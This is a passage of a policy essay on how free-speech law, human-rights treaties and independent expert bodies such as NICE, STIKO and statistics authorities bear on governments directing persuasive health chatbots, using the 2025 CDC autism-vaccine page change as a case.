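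But the message must actually be the government's. For years Boston let private groups fly flags outside its city hall and exercised almost no control over which flags they chose, then refused a Christian flag. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2022 that the flags were the groups' own speech, so the city could not exclude one for its religious viewpoint. In a 2017 trademark case, the justices warned that officials could silence people by putting a seal of approval on private speech and calling it the government's. Merely certifying private chatbots would not let a state claim their answers as official speech and then dictate them.

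Officials can take sides on subjects other than health, even when they are wrong. The Constitution stops the American government from promoting a religion, but a federal chatbot that praised the president's record would be hard to challenge under the First Amendment. Voters are supposed to hold the government accountable for such speech. Free-speech law therefore treats a vaccine chatbot and an official propaganda chatbot much the same, as long as other chatbots remain free to contradict them.

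### Making other people speak

Judges are much stricter about *compelled speech*, in which the state forces a private speaker to carry a message. During the Second World War, West Virginia expelled Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not prescribe what is orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion or other matters of opinion, or force citizens to profess it. A law requiring every chatbot to praise the nation would compel providers to speak, much as West Virginia tried to compel those children.

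Businesses get less protection when they are selling something. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to mention that clients might still owe some costs. A state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human, or that a vaccine maker funds the chatbot, would probably meet this test.

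The Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) shows how narrow this exception is. California required licensed clinics that mainly served pregnant women to tell every client that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and to give a phone number. Legislators were concerned about centres whose owners opposed abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court held 5–4 that it probably violated the First Amendment. *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own and abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also objected that California had exempted most other clinics that served poor women and could have run an information campaign itself.

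California also required unlicensed centres to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no medical licence. This second notice looked more like an ordinary disclosure, but it failed too, because the state had not shown that women mistakenly believed the centres were licensed. A state that wants chatbots to carry a notice should therefore collect evidence that users misunderstand what the notice would tell them.

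Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, quoted examples of governments that had interfered with medical advice. Soviet officials in the 1930s ordered doctors to refuse medical leave to workers on a railway project and to hide the order from their patients. Romania under Nicolae Ceausescu banned advice about birth control to raise the birth rate. The majority did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", but did not say which ones it meant. The dissenters objected that the Court had earlier allowed a state to make doctors who perform abortions tell patients about other forms of help, and saw no good reason to treat California's notice differently.

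Judges are now applying these rules to AI companies. A California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the March 2026 decision in which Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal saw no sign that California was trying to influence what models say, and he thought consumers could use the information to compare models. But he preferred a stricter test than *Zauderer*, one that requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary, and he thought xAI might still win. The case is on appeal, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law remains in effect.

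Another rule protects editorial choices. Texas and Florida tried to limit how large social media platforms remove or demote posts, because their politicians believed the companies were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. By the majority's reasoning, a state could not order a chatbot's maker to give more weight to the official view of immigration or history, or force Truthly, a chatbot that Techdirt describes as openly Catholic, to become neutral about religion.

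Officials may not use threats to get around these rules. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of telling the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its legal violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such conduct would violate the First Amendment. The ABA Journal reports that Vullo was free to criticise the group and to enforce insurance law, but not to threaten enforcement to suppress the group's advocacy. Similarly, a health minister could call a chatbot's vaccine answers dangerous, but could not hint that an unrelated investigation would be dropped if the answers changed.

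### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

These rules protect providers only if a chatbot's answers count as speech, or if the provider's choices in shaping them do. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) distinguishes three possible rights-holders: the chatbot, its users and its developers. Brown is sceptical about giving chatbots rights of their own, because rights protect interests and, on a common philosophical view, today's models have no interests.

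Users have a stronger claim, because freedom of expression includes receiving information. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal of a visa to a Belgian Marxist, but acknowledged that keeping him out of the country affected the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the lawyer Corbin Barthold pointed out that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but Americans still have a right to read him. On this view, a law that barred chatbots from criticising the government would wrong the people who wanted to hear the criticism.

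Governments can also cite the right to information to justify intervening. Brown discusses the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases the right on citizens' interest in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens. Some people conclude that the state should leave information providers alone, and others that it should fund good media or make providers present several views fairly. A parliament that took the second view could require chatbots to correct misinformation and say it was protecting users' rights. Officials would then have to decide what counts as misinformation.

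Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that developers make editorial decisions like those in *Moody* when they select training data and set guardrails. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, told the panel that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

*Moody* itself leaves room for doubt. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote may have been decisive. In her separate opinion, Barrett wrote that people who decide to remove posts taking some position on public health keep their First Amendment protection when they use an algorithm to do it. She was less sure that owners are protected when they tell an AI to remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what is hateful. She also noted that foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights.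 That could weaken a Chinese provider's defence, although its American users could still argue that they have a right to its answers.

By Barrett's reasoning, a company that instructs its chatbot to argue for vaccination has a stronger claim to be speaking than one whose assistant answers whatever people ask, because it has chosen a message. Hiding this belief target may weaken the claim. As Brown explains, American courts decide whether conduct counts as expression partly by considering whether an audience would recognise the message.

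Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, according to Courthouse News, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model are speech. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* adds that Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts Conway's decision with *Walters*, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's output, as if a publisher had written it.

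More recent cases may not settle the question soon. A federal judge in San Jose decided in August 2026 that the First Amendment covers a platform when it blocks content but not when it recommends it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). A widow is also suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she rejects the company's free-speech defence.

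Most of these plaintiffs want compensation for harm, not government control over a chatbot's opinions. But a ruling that chatbot output is never speech would affect both kinds of case. EFF warns that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise it. Judges could avoid this by treating the output as speech while still allowing some claims over dangerous products, since the First Amendment has never protected all speech.

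### Treaties and European law

Many other countries are bound by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

- A law must set it out clearly enough for people to know what they may do.
- It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
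- It must be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows some restrictions on expression for listed purposes, which include public health but not national pride. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2011 that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express an opinion, and that states may not penalise opinions about historical facts.

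Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may sometimes limit how people act on their beliefs, but they may never interfere with the beliefs themselves, even in an emergency. It is hard to say what counts as interference. Coercing people into a belief clearly does, while ordinary persuasion can't, or every advertisement would be a violation. Hidden manipulation lies between the two, and no court has decided when a persuasive chatbot would violate Article 18.

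The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would not cover a chatbot that openly gave parents accurate reasons to vaccinate, but it might cover one that deliberately hid an allergy risk if a child became seriously ill. The ban offers little protection against political persuasion, because it is difficult to prove that someone was significantly harmed by coming to think better of the ruling party.

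### Four measures

Suppose a government is considering four measures, each more demanding than the last. No court has ruled on any of them, so the results below are predictions.

| Measure | American free-speech law | The Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| The health ministry runs its own vaccine chatbot | Lawful | Lawful unless it coerces or seriously manipulates people |
| Every chatbot must link to official vaccine advice | Doubtful | Probably lawful |
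| Every chatbot must endorse that advice | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Every chatbot must uphold national values | Unlawful | Unlawful, apart from narrow rules such as a ban on incitement |

Free-speech law clearly allows the ministry's own chatbot because nobody has to use it or agree with it. Its legality would be more doubtful if a clinic made parents talk to it until they accepted the vaccine. In Europe, a ministry would also have to comply with the AI Act.

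The required link is the hardest case to decide. The provider could let its chatbot answer a question about the HPV vaccine in any way, but the chatbot would have to add the address of the ministry's page. In human-rights terms, this is a small burden for a recognised purpose, and the provider can still disagree with the ministry in the answer. But American judges would see a resemblance to the phone number that California required clinics to display. The link would advertise the state's information instead of describing the provider's product, and the state could publicise its page in other ways. A court might accept the link as a traditional health warning, but judges may no longer consider official advice about vaccines uncontroversial. A notice that no doctor has checked the chatbot's answers would be legally safer, because it describes the product.

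Ministers can also rewrite the linked page without changing the law, and every chatbot would then direct users to the new version. Neither body of law deals well with this weakness.

A duty to endorse the advice would leave providers no room to disagree. Preventing cancer is an important aim, and the advice may be correct, but California's notice was also accurate, and that was not enough to justify requiring it. American judges would ask whether the state had less intrusive options, such as the first two measures. Those measures would also make it hard to show that the duty is necessary, as the Covenant requires. Providers could still face consequences for dangerous advice. A state can regulate medical practice even when that affects what professionals say, so a company whose chatbot treated patients might have to explain a vaccine's risks and benefits before arranging an injection.

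A duty to uphold national values would resemble the rule in *Barnette*. It would probably fail all three of the Covenant's tests, because providers could not tell what the values required, a good national image is not a permitted purpose, and banning peaceful criticism is not necessary for public order. But China's Article 4 also prohibits incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred, and other countries could lawfully restrict both if they defined them narrowly. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind China in the same way as countries that have.

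These results weaken the logical version of the precedent argument, at least in court. A judge who approved the ministry's chatbot would not have to approve the duty to endorse its advice. In *Becerra*, the state's ability to speak for itself was one reason it could not make the clinics speak. A ruling that upheld the duty to endorse vaccine advice would be a much more useful precedent for a later government.

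### Where the law fails

Free-speech law depends on judges who can rule against the government and on officials who obey those rulings. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but its courts do not strike down laws for violating that guarantee. Independent judges can also make mistakes, and only three years before *Barnette*, the Supreme Court had allowed schools to expel children for refusing to salute the flag. Even a company with a good case may have to follow a law for years while courts consider the challenge. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI has challenged both Colorado's AI Act and California's disclosure law. A small developer might comply rather than sue.

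Governments have more control over speech when they pay for it. In 1991 the Supreme Court let the federal government forbid clinics to recommend abortion within a family-planning programme that it funded. But in 2013 it ruled that the government could not require groups that received AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution as their own. An agency can therefore decide how a chatbot it buys should talk about vaccines, but should not be able to demand the same from the provider's public chatbot. The law offers little help if a provider changes both chatbots to keep a valuable customer, as some may do under the 2025 order on federal purchasing.

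Pressure that officials apply in private is the hardest to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown that particular officials had caused particular restrictions that were likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had begun doing so before some of the pressure. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

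Chatbot users would find this even harder to prove. Someone whose post disappears knows what is missing, but someone who gets a cautious answer about a vaccine cannot see what the chatbot would have said a month earlier. The provider could explain what happened, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the government. If an official asked for the change by phone, there may be no document for a court to examine.

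Free-speech law also does little to stop a ministry's own chatbot from misleading people. Suppose a new health minister distrusts the HPV vaccine and has the ministry's chatbot rewritten to discourage it. An American court would be unlikely to find that the change violated anyone's freedom of speech, because the chatbot speaks for the state. Other chatbots could still contradict the new advice, and voters could eventually remove the government.

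## Keeping official health advice independent of politicians

Something similar happened in the United States in November 2025, but to a web page instead of a chatbot. The page, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, had said there was "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* compares the old and new text. The new text said that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had "not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

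Scientists at two of the agency's centres would normally have reviewed such a change. Officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* said that this time political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, wrote the wording and told an employee in the acting director's office to publish it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said that he had personally ordered the change. The department called it a "common-sense update" and argued that research had not definitively ruled out a link.

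No study can prove that a vaccine never causes a condition. Researchers can only look for an effect and fail to find one, which they have done in more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people. The statement that studies have not ruled out a link is therefore technically defensible but misleading as a summary of the evidence, and a truth constraint applied to one claim at a time might not exclude it.

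The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the CDC's page, with an asterisk. During his confirmation hearings, Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote he needed, that he would not remove the CDC's statements to that effect. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that, according to the footnote, the heading had not "been removed due to an agreement" with the chair of the Senate health committee, who is Cassidy. The agreement protected the heading but did not change how the agency decides what to publish around it.

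The department revised the page again in July 2026 as part of a negotiation for Cassidy's support for President Trump's nominee to run the CDC. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the department acknowledged in the new text that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism, which Cassidy accepted as an act of good faith. But according to Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, the page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. It also still cited a 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccination and autism in boys, which the publisher had retracted in May.

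In August, Trump ordered a cut in the number of recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, found that more than a year of research under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link.

### How the new wording affected readers

The psychologist Robert Böhm and three colleagues tested the two versions of the page in an online experiment with 2,989 American adults, published in *Science* in April 2026. One group read the old statement, another read the new one, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about vaccines, science and government, according to CIDRAP News' *Words matter*.

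People who had read the new statement thought side effects were more likely, worried more about safety and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less. *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, a summary from BNITM, the German institute where one of the researchers works, adds that readers became more sympathetic to common strategies of science denial, such as citing only convenient studies and demanding impossible standards of proof. The effect was similar whatever party people supported.

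The experiment measured intentions after a single reading, and the HPV trial showed that intentions can fade without affecting how many people get vaccinated. But parents may see the same message repeatedly. The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted by Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), that the new wording and changes in vaccine recommendations could together have a larger effect than either alone.

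Many people could be influenced on this subject. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, and that most people were unsure about it. These unsure people resemble the undecided participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments, whom a chatbot could persuade in either direction.

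But few people read the CDC's website closely. In the days after the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults which statement was on the site (*Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*). Half were not sure, 20% correctly chose the new statement and 19% chose the old one. A chatbot that took its answers from the page would have brought the new wording to many people who would not otherwise have seen it.

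### Chatbots that follow official advice

A chatbot that looked up the CDC's page before each answer would have changed its message overnight, without anyone at the provider deciding to change it. A chatbot with the old statement in its system prompt would have kept giving it until someone edited the prompt. A chatbot told to follow the CDC in general might have contradicted itself, because the agency's other pages on autism and vaccines had not changed by the following afternoon.

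The outcome would have been worse under the law imagined earlier, which requires every chatbot to endorse official vaccine advice. A provider whose chatbot kept giving the accurate answer would have broken the law. If the law also required persuasion, chatbots would have used each parent's worries to encourage doubt about vaccines.

A chatbot that is not bound to official advice can contradict it, even when the government refers people to that chatbot. In early 2026, RealFood.gov, a federal website promoting the government's new dietary guidelines, invited visitors to ask Grok about food. The guidelines recommended 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight. When reporters asked Grok how much protein people need, it reportedly gave the older figure of 0.8 grams and disputed other parts of the advice.

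Visitors to RealFood.gov therefore got a second opinion that the government had not planned. This is better than a chatbot that can only repeat the minister's view, but it is a poor model for public information. Nobody had made Grok responsible for reviewing the evidence on diet, and its owner had already shown he was willing to change its answers on subjects he cared about. A health agency needs some way to keep a chatbot's advice under the control of experts rather than a minister or a company's owner.

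### Scientific bodies at arm's length

An *arm's-length body* is a publicly funded body whose decisions ministers cannot direct. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, is an example. It decides whether the health service in England should pay for new treatments. Committees of clinicians, economists and lay members examine the evidence, publish a draft for comment and then make a recommendation, which companies and patient groups can appeal. Ministers appoint the board and influence which subjects NICE studies, but they cannot legally dictate the substance of its guidance on a treatment.

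Independence also gives ministers some protection. In its first year, NICE advised against prescribing the flu drug Relenza in the coming winter, because there was too little evidence that it helped the patients most at risk. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, protested furiously and hinted that it might move its business abroad. The health secretary could let the decision stand and point out that experts had made it.

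Later ministers went around NICE instead of overruling it. From 2010 the government ran a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The fund had spent about £1.3 billion by 2016, when the government returned the main decisions to NICE. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2017 that trials had shown longer survival for only 18 of 47 drug uses the fund had paid for. In December 2025, as part of a trade deal over drug prices with the United States, the government agreed to raise the amount that NICE normally considers acceptable for an extra year of healthy life from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. It also proposed letting ministers set this threshold. Ministers would still have no say over any particular drug, but they could change the outcome for many at once by moving the threshold.

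Ministers have a reasonable claim to decide how much to spend on an extra year of life, because that is partly a political question. A similarly general instruction to a health chatbot, such as "emphasise parental choice", would be dangerous because it could alter every conversation without formally changing the committee's scientific findings.

Another British committee, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, advises on vaccines. Since 2009 the health secretary has been legally required to carry out some of its recommendations for England if they are cost-effective. In September 2021 the committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, because it thought the medical benefit only marginally outweighed the known risks. It suggested that ministers ask the UK's chief medical officers about wider effects, such as missed schooling. The medical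 officers recommended one dose, and ministers agreed. Parents could read both opinions and see that they differed mostly on what to count as a benefit.

Germany's standing vaccination committee (STIKO) had a similar but less courteous dispute with politicians. Its members are unpaid experts whom the federal health ministry appoints for three years after consulting the German states. STIKO publishes its reasoning, and its recommendations largely determine which vaccinations health insurers must cover. In June 2021 it recommended COVID-19 vaccination for 12- to 17-year-olds only if they had certain illnesses or other particular reasons to be vaccinated. Politicians pressed it to go further, and Markus Söder, Bavaria's premier, compared its volunteers unfavourably with the professionals at the European medicines regulator.

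In early August, the federal and state health ministers decided to offer the vaccine to all teenagers anyway. Two weeks later STIKO recommended it for all of them, citing new safety data, mainly from the United States. STIKO's chair denied that the committee had given in to pressure. The data were real and the recommendation was probably sound, but the timing made it easy for sceptics to argue that the committee had given in. For those two weeks, the committee had at least prevented politicians from presenting their decision as its advice.

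STIKO's office is at the Robert Koch Institute, a public-health agency that takes instructions from the ministry. Minutes made public in 2024 show that the institute wanted to lower its official rating of the COVID-19 risk in February 2022 and that the ministry refused. Outsiders would have taken the rating for a scientific judgement. STIKO has more protection, but the ministry still has power over its appointments. In 2024 the health minister, Karl Lauterbach, replaced most of its members at once, partly by limiting how many terms they could serve. Few people worried about the advice because Lauterbach supported vaccination, but a minister who opposed vaccines could have used the same power.

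### Statistics that ministers cannot time

Governments have an interest in when the public hears about unemployment or hospital deaths. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created a statistics authority that answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Statisticians decide how to produce official figures and announce the publication date in advance. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics also ended ministers' early access to its figures, which had given them up to a day to prepare a favourable account.

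The chair of the UK Statistics Authority can publicly correct politicians who misuse figures. In September 2017, for example, David Norgrove rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for repeating that Britain would regain control of about £350 million a week by leaving the European Union. That figure left out the money Britain got back. Norgrove called this "a clear misuse of official statistics". But the authority can't impose anything beyond a rebuke, and Johnson stood by the claim.

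American statisticians have less protection. On 1 August 2025, hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the two previous months, Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. The fixed timetable ensured that the public got the bad news on the expected day, but the commissioner's four-year term did not prevent her dismissal, which could make officials afraid to report bad figures in future.

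Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. By October 2023, so few people were answering Britain's main employment survey that the statisticians had to suspend some of its results. Fixed publication dates and public corrections at least make it easier to distinguish an honest failure like this from political interference, and health advice could adopt both.

### Rules for the classroom

Schools faced the problem of state persuasion long before chatbot makers did. In England, section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. Academies, which are state schools outside local authority control, have similar duties under other rules.

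The best-known case involved something rather like a public-interest chatbot. In 2007 the government planned to send *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change, to every state secondary school in England. Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, went to court to stop it. Mr Justice Burton found that the film's central scientific claims were well supported, but that it was political and departed from mainstream science in nine places. For example, it suggested that the sea could rise by up to 20 feet in the near future, a rise that scientists expected to take millennia if it happened at all.

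Burton allowed schools to show the film only after the government agreed to send teachers revised notes that identified these problems. In his view, balance meant presenting the issue fairly and dispassionately, not giving climate sceptics equal time.

Under the education department's 2022 guidance on applying the law, schools need not present unfounded denials of human-caused climate change for the sake of balance, but they should treat the choice of policies to deal with it as a political issue. The same approach would suit vaccine chatbots, which could state plainly that the HPV vaccine is safe and still give both sides on whether schools should require it.

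However, enforcement of the law depends largely on complaints, and ministers write the guidance on what counts as political. In 2020 the department told schools not to use materials from organisations with "extreme political stances", and gave a wish to abolish capitalism as one example. This let the party in power use a rule against partisan teaching to describe its opponents as extreme. Critics objected that the guidance would exclude much ordinary socialist thought.

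German teachers rely on a professional agreement instead. In 1976, when left and right were fighting over civic education, the state agency for civic education in Baden-Württemberg invited scholars from both camps to the town of Beutelsbach. One participant, Hans-Georg Wehling, wrote down three principles on which they seemed to agree:

- Teachers may not overwhelm pupils with a desired opinion and so prevent them from forming their own.
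- What is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

The Beutelsbach consensus became the accepted standard across Germany without a vote on its text, and several states have since written it into their rules. A minister cannot easily repeal a norm that teachers of all parties have learned in their training. The consensus's ban on overwhelming pupils is also stricter than a requirement to be truthful, since it would rule out a chatbot that overwhelmed a hesitant user with accurate arguments.

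The CDC case exposes a weakness in the second principle. Scientists agree that vaccines do not cause autism, but the subject becomes politically controversial once the health secretary and the president dispute it. If a chatbot had to present every political controversy as open, politicians could create doubt just by disagreeing with the evidence. The rule works better if the chatbot relies on scholarship to judge which factual questions are open, and on politics only to judge which policy questions are.

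People can also use the consensus to intimidate teachers. In 2018 the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, began setting up websites where pupils could report teachers who allegedly broke the duty of neutrality by criticising the party. The consensus does not require teachers to stay silent about a party's positions, but some may have decided that silence was safer. A complaints system for chatbots could have the same effect on providers if a complaint alone were enough to start an investigation.

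### The American ban on covert propaganda

Since 1951, American spending laws have barred federal agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. Congress never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets it as covering purely partisan material, self-praise by agencies, and *covert propaganda*, which hides the government's role from its audience.

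In 2004 the GAO examined a campaign for a new law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The agency in charge had sent television stations finished news reports, with a script for the newsreader. In one, a woman who worked for a contractor signed off like a journalist, saying "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting". The stations knew the source of the reports but viewers did not, and the GAO ruled in May that this was covert propaganda. In January 2005 it reached the same conclusion about a White House office's videos against drug use, even though discouraging teenagers from taking drugs was a worthy aim.

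The GAO had been much more lenient towards the open part of the Medicare campaign. It found notable omissions in the leaflets and advertisements but did not consider these materials illegal, partly because people could see that the government had produced them. Under the same approach, a health agency could not secretly pay a company to put a vaccine message into the answers of the company's ordinary chatbot, but an openly official chatbot could be quite one-sided. The revised autism page would not count as covert propaganda, because the CDC published it under its own name.

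Enforcement was weak as well. The GAO can tell Congress that an agency broke the law, but it cannot punish anyone. In March 2005 the Justice Department rejected the GAO's interpretation and argued that agencies could hide their role if a video was purely informational. The White House told agencies to follow the Justice Department. Although the executive branch ignored the GAO's public rulings, they gave Congress a specific abuse to forbid. That May, Congress required every such news report to include a clear notice that the government had made or paid for it.

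### Rules for a chatbot's target

Anyone who sets a health chatbot's belief target can draw several rules from these institutions. The rules build on the earlier marks of indoctrination, particularly the requirement that the target change with the evidence, by specifying who decides when to change it.

**Appointment and removal.** A committee of experts should set the target, and a minister should not be able to replace the whole committee at once. Kennedy did this in 2025 when he removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the CDC. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had not complied with the American law requiring such committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy blocked 13 of the new members,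 set aside votes the committee had taken, and stopped a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccinations.

The order protected the earlier advice but left no working committee. By early October the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government complained that it could not issue recommendations on flu shots, and the appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had justified blocking the appointees. Preventing the problem would be better than relying on a court to repair it. Members could serve staggered six-year terms, with a third leaving every two years, so a minister would need about four years to appoint a majority. Medical and scientific societies could nominate candidates. A minister could dismiss a member only for misconduct or incapacity, with published reasons, and members whose terms had ended would stay until their successors arrived.

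Some people object that this gives unelected experts too much power. This objection is reasonable when the advice involves value judgements, as it did in the British decision on vaccinating teenagers. A minister should therefore remain free to disagree, but in their own name. The chatbot could then tell parents what the committee and the minister each recommend, but it should not present the minister's opinion as the committee's finding.

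The committee should have to publish a review of the evidence, naming the scientists responsible, before anyone can change the target. Böhm and colleagues recommend that health authorities openly document significant changes to their messages, match them to the evidence and, where possible, test beforehand how the public understands them. If the CDC had been under such a rule, the appointees would have had to explain publicly why more than 40 studies were not enough.

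They could still have produced a poor review. The CDC justified the changes to its page by casting doubt on a widely cited Danish study from 2002, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. The page also relied on a 2014 government review to claim that the hepatitis B study, which was later retracted, was reliable. So a review should be open to outside criticism before it takes effect, and if any study it depends on is retracted, the committee should have to reconsider it within a few weeks.

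The rule should not force a chatbot to keep recommending a vaccine after a new danger appears. In July 1999 the CDC suspended its recommendation of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, after reports of a rare bowel obstruction. The warning could not wait for a full review. The committee and the medicines regulator should each be able to stop a chatbot's persuasion immediately. The chatbot would then give neutral information about the possible risk until the review was finished. A minister who wanted it to argue against the vaccine would still have to follow the whole procedure.

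The chatbot should also be honest about uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) stresses that the *Science* experiment was not an argument for hiding uncertainty. An authority should mention what remains unknown in proportion to what is known. On autism, that means explaining that very large studies have found no risk, though no study can prove there is none.

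The law or contract that sets up the chatbot should list every claim it may argue for, such as that the HPV vaccine is safe and prevents most cervical cancers. Listing "public health" would be too broad, because officials could extend it to almost any policy. Compulsory vaccination, the ministry's record and the minister's honesty should stay off the list. If a parent asks about them, the chatbot can answer as an ordinary assistant would, without trying to persuade the parent to side with the government. Adding to the list should require a public vote in parliament, since a change to a system prompt attracts no attention.

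It can be hard to list the health claims a chatbot should promote, for example about diet. The advice to eat fewer sugary snacks has strong support, but the right amount of protein may depend on a person's age, health and activity. A committee that can't state a claim clearly enough to list it probably shouldn't instruct a chatbot to persuade people of it.

**Recorded dissent.** The committee should publish its votes and any minority opinion, and the chatbot should mention a serious split when it matters to the user's decision. Parents of healthy teenagers in 2021 would have wanted to know that experts found the medical case finely balanced. A chatbot that concealed a conflict between official advice and an outside medical body would also withhold information that many users would act on. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of people said they would follow the American Medical Association if it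 contradicted the CDC on a vaccine's safety, while 16% would follow the CDC, 21% would follow neither, and the rest were unsure.

But anyone can organise a group with an official-sounding name and say it disagrees. The committee should decide in advance which professional bodies count, and the chatbot should describe how much support each side has. Otherwise a small campaign could make a settled question look open, which is also the problem with Beutelsbach's second principle.

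Dissent also helps people judge whether a body has lost its independence. Trust in the CDC now depends heavily on who is in power. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* reports that trust fell from 80% to 48% among women and from 77% to 43% among Black adults, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. When people can see that experts appointed under different governments reached the same conclusion, they have a better reason to believe it than the agency's name.

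Each target should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the committee reviews and renews it. The expiry date should be public from the start, like the date of a statistical release, so that nobody can time the renewal decision to suit an election. An expiry date would also limit the damage from a bad target, since its supporters would have to defend it again.

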